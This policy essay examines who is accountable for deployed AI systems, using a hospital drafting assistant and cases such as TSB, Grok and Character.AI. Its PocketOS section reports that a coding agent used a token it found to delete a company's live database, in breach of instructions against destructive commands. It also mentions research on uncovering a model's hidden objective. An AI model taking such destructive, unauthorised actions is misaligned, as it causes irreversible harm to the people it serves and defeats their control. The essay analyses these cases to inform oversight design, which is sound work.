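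The EU's AI Act comes closer than the frontier rules to requiring a named person for each deployment, because Article 26 will make deployers of high-risk systems assign oversight to suitable people, which puts responsible people inside the deployer. But even if the drafting assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital could assign oversight to all of its doctors, with each overseeing only their own drafts. Comparing drafts across doctors would reveal the missing side effects, but no one would have to do it.

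Outside the rules for frontier AI, the British government has something closer to a deployment owner. It asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool within the scope of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The record has a space for the tool's "senior responsible owner", which bodies usually fill with a job title, so anyone with a complaint about the tool at least knows which post to ask for. But the record doesn't give that official a budget or the power to change a supplier's model.

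A hospital could go further on its own by writing a statement of responsibilities for the drafting assistant. The statement might make the head of informatics answerable for the drafts in every clinic and let her turn them off without asking anyone. She would get the integrator's logs, a weekly sample of doctors' corrections and a pharmacist's help one day a week. She would report to the board's quality committee every three months, and a named deputy would take over if she left. The hospital can arrange all of this itself except the logs, which depend on the integrator. She would also need the developer to tell her about changes to the model, but the developer has never signed a contract with the hospital.

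## Who can see a problem and who can stop the model

The head of informatics can turn the drafts off but may not know that the developer has changed the model. The developer, who knows about the change, may not know that her hospital exists. The four views on responsibility first disagree over this mismatch. A law that holds someone responsible for a fault they can neither see nor stop may decide who pays for the harm, but it won't get the fault fixed sooner.

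### Four ways to get a model

How the model reaches the hospital largely determines which organizations can see a problem and which can stop the model. A developer can offer the model in its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can let other companies' software send requests to the model through a programming interface, or API. It can let a cloud platform run the model on the platform's computers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

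| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who can read them | Who can change the model | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer's authorized staff; users see their own chats | Developer | Developer, for everyone |
| Developer's API | Integrator; developer for a limited time | Integrator; developer, to look into misuse | Developer; integrator can choose among versions on offer | Developer, for any customer; integrator, for its product |
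| Cloud platform | Integrator; sometimes the platform | Integrator; sometimes the platform; usually not the developer | Developer makes new versions; platform chooses which to offer | Platform, for any customer; integrator, for its product |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, for that copy only |

In its own app, the developer has nearly all the information and control. When an instruction Anthropic added made Claude Code worse, the company could remove it four days later because it ran the whole product. The user's employer, however, may see nothing. Rao and colleagues report complaints at NIST's workshops that organizations don't know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. If a doctor pastes a patient's message into a chat app at home, the developer has a record of it but the hospital doesn't.

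With an API, customers can limit what the developer sees. As of 2025, OpenAI normally kept what API customers sent and received for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but it let approved customers have none of this content kept. Anthropic offered a similar option. A hospital has good reason to want this option for patients' messages. But if a patient complains in June about a draft from May, the developer will have no copy to check. The hospital or the integrator can still keep its own logs, but if neither does, there may be no record at all.

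The developer can also cut off an API customer, for safety or other reasons. The market research firm IDC (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its models from the service that the coding tool Cursor manages for its users, and interprets this as an attempt to control how OpenAI's strongest models reach programmers. Users with their own OpenAI accounts could keep using supported models in Cursor, but Cursor no longer chose the model or handled the billing for them. An integrator that depends on one developer has to plan for losing access in this way as well as for safety faults.

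The hospital in the example gets its model through a cloud platform. Of the three hosted arrangements, this is the one where the developer sees the least. In 2025 Microsoft told its cloud customers that OpenAI couldn't see their prompts or the model's replies, and Amazon made a similar promise about the companies whose models it hosts. The developer may also be unable to stop the model everywhere at once. Amazon's platform kept listing Claude 3 Haiku for months after Anthropic had retired it from its own service, though that was a planned retirement, so it doesn't show what Anthropic could have done in an emergency.

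Only whoever downloads a copy of an open-weight model can log everything it does, change it or switch it off. One workshop attendee called such models "impossible to retract". A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version and urge people to use it, but can't force them to. However, a hospital that runs its own copy won't get unannounced updates and can keep patients' messages on its own computers. It needs engineers who can run the model and investigate its faults, and few hospitals have many.

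These differences weaken the case for any rule that puts the same party in charge of every deployment. A developer can reasonably monitor its own app, but it can't monitor a copy on a hospital's server. The developer can still be responsible for a flaw it trained into the model before release, wherever the copy ends up.

### The evidence that the responsible party lacks

A second difficulty with logs, according to Rao and colleagues, is that they end up in different places. One draft might leave a record at the hospital, another at the integrator and a third at the cloud platform. Unless all three use the same reference number for the draft, somebody has to match the records by time and guesswork. Companies may also be unable to hand over their records, because the logs contain personal data that the law doesn't let them share without consent or because they have promised business customers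 to keep the contents private.

Even complete records of use may not be enough to explain a fault. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Like that team, a hospital lacks samples of the training data. A pharmacist can find a missing side effect by comparing the draft with the patient's chart, which is much easier than finding a hidden objective, but it is harder to explain why the model left the side effect out.

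The law often requires the organization with the least evidence to explain what the AI did. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, argues that EU law is getting better at deciding who has a legal duty, but that other companies still hold the records needed to carry it out. Business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system looked up, the settings, or any changes other software made to the answer afterward.

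At the hospital, such a log would contain the patient's question and a draft reply that didn't mention side effects. It wouldn't show whether the integrator had lowered the word limit in the prompt, the developer had changed the model, or the software had failed to fetch the patient's medication list. Each fault would need a different repair, made by different people.

Piernot gives no figures for how often this happens. Some of the gap looks avoidable, since an integrator could save its prompt and the retrieved documents with each draft. The model version is harder to record, because a developer may change a model without changing its name, as DeepSeek did. An owner at the hospital could use the contract to require that prompts and documents be saved, but would need the developer's cooperation to record the model version.

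Members of the public can see even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they published 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. Developers earned 25% of the points available for data on how people use their models, 29% for information on who uses them and in which products, and 43% for information on monitoring after release. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero for information on monitoring.

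The drop since 2024 is hard to interpret, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% the year before. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

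The index measures what companies publish, so a developer that monitors its models carefully but doesn't publish the results would get a low score. The monitoring score covers things like rewards for finding flaws and public reports of misuse, and a company could have all of these without checking whether a hospital's drafts are correct.

The most useful finding for the hospital is that the two highest scorers, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how heavily people use their models and for what. Under the index's rules, a developer gets credit for admitting that it lacks a piece of information if it names the party that has it, so a developer can score high on usage while knowing little about it. If even companies that take disclosure this seriously don't know what their business customers are doing, a law that makes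 developers responsible for watching every deployment must also require somebody to give them that information.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 involved four companies: PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software; Cursor, which supplied the coding agent; Anthropic, which developed the agent's model; and Railway, which hosted the data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, dates the deletion to April 24. PocketOS and Railway have both published accounts, so it is possible to trace fairly well what each company controlled.

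In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent used the access token it had found and deleted the storage volume that held the live data with one command in nine seconds. Crane believed the backups were gone too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

PocketOS controlled which tokens the agent could find and whether its data had a recent backup with another company. Its staff had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew it could delete data.

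Railway controlled what the token could do and whether a deletion was final. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that its system received a valid token and command and carried out the command as it would have for a customer's own script.

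Cursor controlled the agent's standing instructions and when the agent had to ask a person before acting. Crane says the instructions from Cursor and from his own company both forbade destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Anthropic controlled the training that made the model more or less likely to obey such instructions, but had no control over the token or Railway's deletion rules.

Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Most importantly, both accounts agree that a token for managing web addresses could erase a company's data.

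Somebody at Railway already knew about the missing delay. On April 13, eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and lost live data. The customer described the loss on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee confirmed in a reply that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and that the API deleted data immediately and permanently. Railway's software later marked the question as solved because nobody had added to it. Railway had the information and could have acted on it, but if the employee told the engineers, it didn't lead to a change before PocketOS lost its data.

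Crane blamed Cursor and Railway at length but said much less about his own company's token and backups. He said he would write separately about the model's share of the responsibility. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. That Saturday, customers arrived at car rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

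Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. The company had kept separate disaster backups that its website no longer showed. It then made API deletions reversible for 48 hours and promised to make the choice of tokens clearer. Cursor and Anthropic don't seem to have commented publicly in the first days.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since language models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. The record of the commands the agent ran is much better evidence, and in this case the company that used the agent had that record.

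*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, August 2026) argues that when such agents fail, "the failure is everyone's and no one's", since no single party controls every link in the chain. That seems too pessimistic here, because two public accounts are enough to show what each of the four companies that contributed could have done differently. The essay is more convincing when it says that agents act faster than people can step in. A named owner at PocketOS couldn't have stopped a nine-second deletion, but if she had thought of it beforehand, she could have tested the backups and asked what the token was able to do.

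### Sharing logs, reports and summaries

Several remedies would give the responsible party more information, and they differ widely in cost and in what they reveal about patients. One is for all the hospitals to send their findings to the integrator. Suppose a fault spoils one draft in 2,000 at each of 50 hospitals, and each hospital has someone read 100 drafts a week. Even if readers recognize every bad draft they see, one hospital has only about a 5% chance of finding one in a given week, and would probably take it for a one-off. Together, the 50 hospitals would find about ten in a month, which would give the integrator a pattern to investigate.

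The hospitals could send the integrator all 5,000 drafts they read each week, along with the patients' messages. If removing names and other personal details took two minutes per draft, the work would take about 167 hours a week, or four full-time employees. Some patients would still be identifiable from details such as a rare disease and a date. Software can do part of the work, but Rao and colleagues cite research in which automatic detectors missed much of the sensitive material in chat logs.

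Sending only the two or three bad drafts found each week would take a few minutes and expose far fewer patients. A duty to pass on such reports therefore seems a better first step than sharing whole logs. But readers can report only the faults they notice, so the hospital and the integrator should still keep full logs. An investigator could then open the relevant ones when reports suggest a problem, and most patients' messages would stay where they are.

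Reports need to go both up to suppliers and down to their other customers. Railway's customer reported the permanent deletion on April 13, and a warning to other customers might have given PocketOS more than a week to move its token or copy its data elsewhere. The EU's AI Act will require some notices up the chain but has few provisions for warning a supplier's other customers. Workshop attendees told NIST that there are few incentives to report incidents, and a hospital that describes its own fault in writing may help a patient sue it. Blinded reports, which leave out the hospital's name, would reduce the fear of being sued, but the integrator might then have trouble finding the right logs.

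Developers can also study how a model is used without employees reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool uses AI to group conversations and summarize them in general terms. According to Rao and colleagues, its main limitation is that more privacy means less detail. Suppose a summary leaves out any topic with fewer than 1,000 conversations, so that nobody can recognize a patient. A drug that comes up in 40 messages would be left out, and the developer wouldn't see that a warning about it was missing. Such summaries can show a developer that its model is answering many medical questions, which could help it decide what to test, but they are poor at finding a rare error. The developer also needs access to the conversations, so the tool can't help with messages that only the cloud platform or the hospital can see.

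One NIST attendee said that customers have to be persuaded of the need for monitoring, because otherwise they have no incentive to pay extra for it. If an integrator employed two people for $300,000 a year to handle reports and investigate logs, it could charge 50 hospitals $6,000 each. That is less than a third of the $20,000 for an analyst in the earlier example, though each hospital would still have to pay somebody to read the drafts. With only five hospitals, the charge would be $60,000 each, and a small integrator would probably do without the two employees. Requiring all integrators to do this work would keep those that do it from losing sales to cheaper ones that don't, although customers would eventually pay with or without a requirement. It could also drive small integrators out of the market.

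### An agreed right to suspend

The hospital, the integrator and the cloud platform can each already stop the drafts, but they may hesitate because stopping can cost them money. An integrator that has guaranteed a working service could owe 50 hospitals compensation if it switches off the assistant over a false alarm. A contract can remove this obstacle by stating who may suspend the service, what evidence they need, whom they must tell, and who pays for the interruption.

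An owner doesn't need strong evidence to suspend a model when the interruption costs little. The assistant in an earlier example saved a hospital $25,000 a year in doctors' time, or about $480 a week. If a suspected fault would cause $5,000 of harm a week, a week's suspension is worthwhile if the fault has more than about a 10% chance of being real. Doctors would go back to writing their own replies, as they did before. PocketOS's customers couldn't do without their booking software so easily. An owner would want stronger evidence before stopping a system like that, and a tested way to carry on without it.

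The organizations also differ in how much they shut down when they act. The hospital can switch off one deployment and the integrator one product. If the developer withdraws a model because its drafts leave out side effects, programmers and translators who had no problem with it lose it too. It therefore makes most sense for the deployer to have the first right to suspend the model, and for the others to be able to act if the deployer doesn't or if the same fault appears in many places. With open weights, nobody further up can act, so more depends on whether the deployer is paying attention.

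None of these rights would have helped during the nine seconds at PocketOS. When agents act that fast, companies have to limit in advance what the agent can access, and delay its most harmful actions or make them reversible, as Railway did afterward. The drafting assistant already has such a delay, because a doctor has to send each draft to the patient, but this protects the patient only if the doctor notices what the draft has left out.

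## Whether naming an owner changes what gets done

Even if the hospital gave its head of informatics the logs, a pharmacist's help and the power to turn the drafts off, she might check no more than anyone did before. Researchers don't seem to have compared AI deployments that have a named owner with similar ones that don't. The nearest evidence comes from software companies, which can count the faults in each part of a program, and from British banks, whose senior managers have had named responsibilities since 2016.

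### Code with one main author

Some parts of a large program are mostly one engineer's work, while dozens of people have changed others. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) measured this difference in Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each part, it recorded the share of changes made by the most active engineer and the number of minor contributors, people who had each made less than 5% of the changes. Parts with many minor contributors tended to fail more, before and after release, and parts where one engineer had made a large share of the changes tended to fail less.

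Other results are mixed. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, had already found a similar pattern in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, though its strength varied between projects. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later Microsoft study, describes a replication on open-source software that raised doubts about the idea. The Microsoft researchers then examined individual files in four of the company's products and again found a link between ownership and quality. About three quarters of the files they flagged from ownership data contained a bug, but they flagged only 38% of the files that had one.

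By contrast, a study by Foyzur Rahman and Premkumar Devanbu, reviewed by Aranda (2011) in *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, found that lines of code engineers later had to repair were more often the work of a single person than other code was. An engineer's experience with the file being edited mattered more than general experience, so familiarity with the file may be what reduces defects.

In most of these studies, the "owner" is whoever made the most changes, and the company may never have made that person responsible for the result. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, object that this definition also leaves out the people who review other engineers' changes. Difficult code may also have both more engineers working on it and more bugs. The research gives the hospital some reason to choose an owner who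 will work with the assistant long enough to know it well, but it can't show that appointing her will reduce errors.

### Bankers' opinions and measured results

Britain's Senior Managers regime is a closer comparison because it does assign responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of banks and insurers in which 94% of the 117 senior managers who answered said the regime had improved behavior in the industry. The banks' trade association had earlier surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions, and those results were also favorable, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

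Managers answering the regulator's survey were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and the regulator advised caution for this reason. This is a bigger problem than the sample size, which Reid criticizes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. The survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the regulator supervises, but that could be enough if the firms were typical.

Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024) and heard more divided views. Some described more careful decisions and better records of them, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risks to protect themselves. For *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh studied a similar regime in Australia through a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organizations.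 They concluded that the regime made executives feel more accountable and work more diligently. According to slides by Sheedy, the interviews included people in risk, compliance and assurance, who are probably better witnesses than the executives themselves, though they too were giving opinions.

Measured results are scarcer. In an independent yearly survey, the share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the survey measures opinion, the group of employees changed, and nobody surveyed a comparable industry without the regime. Pay records are stronger evidence. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut somebody's variable pay, but the Prudential Regulation Authority couldn't confirm that the regime had added to such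 cuts.

Penalties were rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other regulator involved, had fined one person under the regime by September 2020. By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Few fines could mean that managers were preventing problems or that regulators weren't pursuing cases. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about which explanation was right.

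None of this shows whether banks with named managers harmed fewer customers. The regime applied to banks from 2016, fully to insurers from 2018 and to most other financial firms from 2019. Researchers could therefore compare complaints or system failures in firms that came under it at different times, which would be much better evidence than another survey of managers.

### The TSB migration

A British regulator fined a named owner over his handling of another organization's work. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former parent, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, the two planned to move TSB to a new platform that SABIS, Sabadell's technology business, would build and run. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no contracts with them.

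Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the move and for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make the bank's services unstable. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what happened next.

TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and those services had problems. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the board heard that TSB still didn't understand the risks it faced from SABIS and its suppliers. The bank postponed the main move but never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

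On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on assurances from its most important suppliers, nearly all of which came with caveats. SABIS finished the tests on April 17, but Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter. That day he signed a statement saying he was satisfied that TSB could rely on SABIS's confirmation. The board received a 972-page memo about the move, but nobody included the letter in the board's papers.

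TSB made the move on the weekend of April 20 to 22 and could not reverse it. Online, telephone and branch services failed, affecting 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully fix the problems until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

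The regulator fined Abarca himself £81,620 on April 13, 2023, almost five years after the failure, because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. It didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It started from £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and took off 30% because he settled.

Abarca had most of what an owner needs, including information about the early failures, a large staff, outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, and enough influence to have helped postpone the move once. Naming an owner still didn't prevent the failure. A penalty five years later can't repair anything, so it can improve monitoring only if other managers expect similar penalties.

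The notice does set a useful standard for owners who depend on other companies. It says senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and that even with the right contract they must check what the supplier does. By that standard, the hospital's head of informatics couldn't rely on an email from the integrator saying the new model works well. She would have to ask which tests the integrator had run and whether any were unfinished. But unlike Abarca, who had a contract with his supplier, she has none with the developer.

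### Who owns risk at AI companies

Twelve companies had published policies on the most serious risks of frontier AI by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no such policy. The table shows how the other five assigned responsibility in the policies the institute examined, most of them from 2025.

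| Developer | Who decides | Who advises or monitors | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Board committee, which can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve response plans | AGI Safety Council | The same councils |
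| Meta | A leadership team, members not stated | Unclear | The same leadership team |
| xAI | Not defined | Risk owners, not named | Nobody identified |

Anthropic came closest to naming an owner. The person in one position helped decide on releases and made sure the company carried out its policy. OpenAI's safety group could recommend against releasing a model, but the company's leaders could reject the advice. A committee can do this work well, but it is harder to tell which member should have noticed a problem.

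Like Commitment 8, these policies deal mainly with catastrophic risks. The companies may also have assigned more responsibilities internally than they published.

### Grok's images of real people

xAI did promise owners. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) described "designating risk owners" and making them responsible for reducing the risks the company had identified. It gave no names or job titles and didn't say that an owner could stop a system. The framework concentrated on malicious use, such as help with weapons, and loss of control. It also described how the company watched people's public exchanges with Grok, its chatbot, on the social network X so that it could respond quickly to problems.

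A revised version from xAI (2025), dated December 31, added periodic audits to the risk owners' duties, along with watching for critical incidents, partly by monitoring public comments on X. By then, X users were asking Grok to make sexualized images of real people. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of whom appeared to be women.

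X's first public response focused on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, X had told Ofcom it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

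The problem continued after that. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on Grok's platform. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its own investigation in October. It was enforcing duties that belong to the company that runs the platform, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains, so the company would pay any fine, not a risk owner.

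Lack of information doesn't explain this failure well, because xAI had trained the model and owned X, where many of the images appeared in public, so it didn't have to rely on reports from a distant customer. But the public record doesn't show whether anyone at xAI was the risk owner for sexualized images, or whether such a person objected and was overruled, so we can't conclude that a real owner would have failed. As this case shows, outsiders can learn little from a promise to appoint owners when the company doesn't publish what those owners are responsible for or what they can stop.

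The xAI (2026) framework that took effect on June 30 still assigns risk owners without identifying them, and it no longer makes them responsible for audits. One improvement is that owners should now also monitor reports from employees, users and companies that build on the model. The framework's four main risk categories are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company may consider other risks, but the framework doesn't mention sexualized images.

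### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner could do little good, and it could also do harm. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for something they had little power to control, which protects the system and the company behind it. She called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

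One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts gave the operators much of the blame. Elish argues that the system's design made some of the operators' mistakes likely, and that designers are less visible when people look for somebody to blame.

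In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road. Federal investigators criticized both her inattention and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

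The doctor who sends a bad draft is the person at the hospital most likely to be blamed, since she had a few minutes to catch an error that several companies had failed to prevent. Naming an owner might protect her by shifting attention to someone with more control. But if the named owner is a head of informatics who can't see the integrator's logs or refuse a new model, the hospital has only changed which employee takes the blame.

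Abarca is a weaker example of a crumple zone than he may first appear. SABIS and its suppliers did much of the work that failed, but he had the power to ask for better evidence and didn't. His fine was also in addition to the bank's, which was nearly 600 times as large.

### When blame keeps people quiet

An owner who expects to be punished for every fault has a reason not to record them. Suppose the hospital cuts the head of informatics's bonus by $5,000 whenever she reports a serious fault, and a fault she conceals has a 10% chance of being discovered. Concealing a fault then costs her $500 on average, compared with $5,000 for reporting it. To make reporting cheaper, the hospital would have to add a penalty of more than $45,000 for concealment. If it didn't cut her bonus for reporting, even a small penalty for concealment would be enough.

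In Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital nursing units, units whose managers were more open to discussing mistakes had higher recorded error rates, apparently because nurses there felt safer reporting them. Edmondson had expected better-run teams to make fewer mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to judge an owner by the number of faults she reports.

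In 2001, a new Danish law protected air traffic controllers from punishment for errors they reported themselves. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year under the law. Much of that increase came from minor events that controllers hadn't previously had to report. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other are a fairer comparison, and they rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers were probably reporting a larger share of these incidents, since the number that occurred is unlikely to have tripled.

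British finance has a milder version of the problem. Under the Senior Managers regime, firms must exchange references about the past conduct of senior staff, but Hickman and Brener found that some firms write vague ones because they fear lawsuits. Firms must also notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts under its rules, and it called the number of notifications modest. Most managers may have behaved well, but firms may also have avoided the formal steps that trigger a notification.

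### Conditions that make the job fair

The best protection against becoming a scapegoat is the power to stop the system. An owner who can turn off the drafts without permission can fairly be held responsible for leaving them on. But that power has to last. TSB's board gave up its fallback option 10 days before the move began, and after the move the bank could not return to the old platform. The hospital is in a better position because its doctors can go back to writing their own replies, as long as the hospital doesn't cut their hours on the assumption that the assistant will always be available.

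Doctors also need to be able to report a bad draft, including one they sent by mistake, without being disciplined for reporting it. This protection shouldn't cover deliberate harm, or an owner who receives the reports and ignores them. It also shouldn't stop an injured patient from suing the hospital. Some AI developers already offer part of this protection to their own staff. Anthropic and xAI told employees they could anonymously report breaches of company safety policy, while the Future of Life Institute found no such channel in the policies of Google DeepMind or Meta. Doctors at a hospital would need a separate channel, since they don't work for the developers.

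The hospital should judge the owner by the "reasonable steps" test that British regulators apply to senior managers. Going by the TSB notice, those steps include reassessing a supplier after early failures, asking whether the promised tests are finished, and showing the board the evidence as well as the manager's own conclusion.

This standard can encourage defensive paperwork. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees complained about it, and TSB produced 972 pages that left out the letter that mattered. The hospital could reduce the problem by agreeing on a short list of checks before launch and asking the owner for proof of only those.

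The standard also helps when the owner can't get what she needs. If the integrator won't say how it tested a new model, she can keep the old version while it remains available, or turn the drafts off. If her superiors order her to keep the drafts on, she can record her objection and their reasons. They are then mainly responsible for that decision, and the next person in the job will know from her notes which questions the integrator never answered.

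## What happens when the owner leaves, sells the system or closes

Those notes are useful only if somebody takes over the job. An organization that names an owner at launch can later lose that person, or what that person needs to do the work, in at least five ways.

| Event | What the deployment loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| The owner leaves | Her knowledge, and a person who answers for the system | Budget, contracts and logs |
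| The hospital reorganizes | Her authority, budget or helpers | The same person, perhaps with the same title |
| The integrator sells the product | Staff who don't move to the buyer | The software and its customers |
| The integrator goes bankrupt | Staff, and later perhaps the service | Legal duties, as long as it keeps operating |
| The developer retires the model | The version that the hospital tested | The owner and everything else |

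If one owner in five leaves or changes jobs each year, only about half of those named at launch will still be in place after three years. Open-source software gives some idea of what happens when they leave. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) studied 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The main developers had abandoned 315 of them, and new developers took over 128 of those (41%). The newcomers said their main difficulties were lack of time and getting permission to change the code. A hospital, unlike a volunteer project, can order an employee to take over, but only after someone notices that the post is empty.

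A reorganization is harder to notice because nobody leaves. Suppose the hospital merges informatics into a larger technology department. The hospital's records still list the former head of informatics as the owner, and she still gets the weekly sample of doctors' corrections. But she now needs her new manager's approval to turn the drafts off, and the pharmacist who helped her has moved to another project.

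### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A sale and a bankruptcy can happen together, as they did at Character.AI, whose app let people chat with invented characters. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots pushed children toward self-harm and suicide. Character.AI trained models and ran the app itself, so its case should be simpler than that of the hospital, where several companies share the work.

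The company behind Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which let it keep operating while a court supervised the sale of its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that the app was still running but would close unless someone made a suitable bid to continue it.

By then Disney, which wanted to license some of the company's technology, had hired 66 of the 86 full-time employees (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Eighteen remained, six of them on the safety team, and the company expected only eight to stay until the end of the case. The former chief executive became Disney's head of technology (Lang, 2026, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*). The app still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a government filing (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential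 sale of Character.AI chats*). That is one safety employee for every two million users, though software and outside contractors may have done much of the safety work.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the conditions included effective age checks, limits on training models with users' chats, and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers.

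On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to make the opening bid for the app, at $10 million. The LLC had been created the day before (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge later allowed the bid on condition that Character.AI name the buyer's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

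The contract signed on November 16 gave users little protection. Character.AI made promises about users' consent and age checks, but these lapsed when the sale closed. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) found no commitment by the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale. The contract also required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for earlier chats.

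The coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, objected to the sale, which covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. They argued that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and that the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards states require for companion chatbots. They also asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

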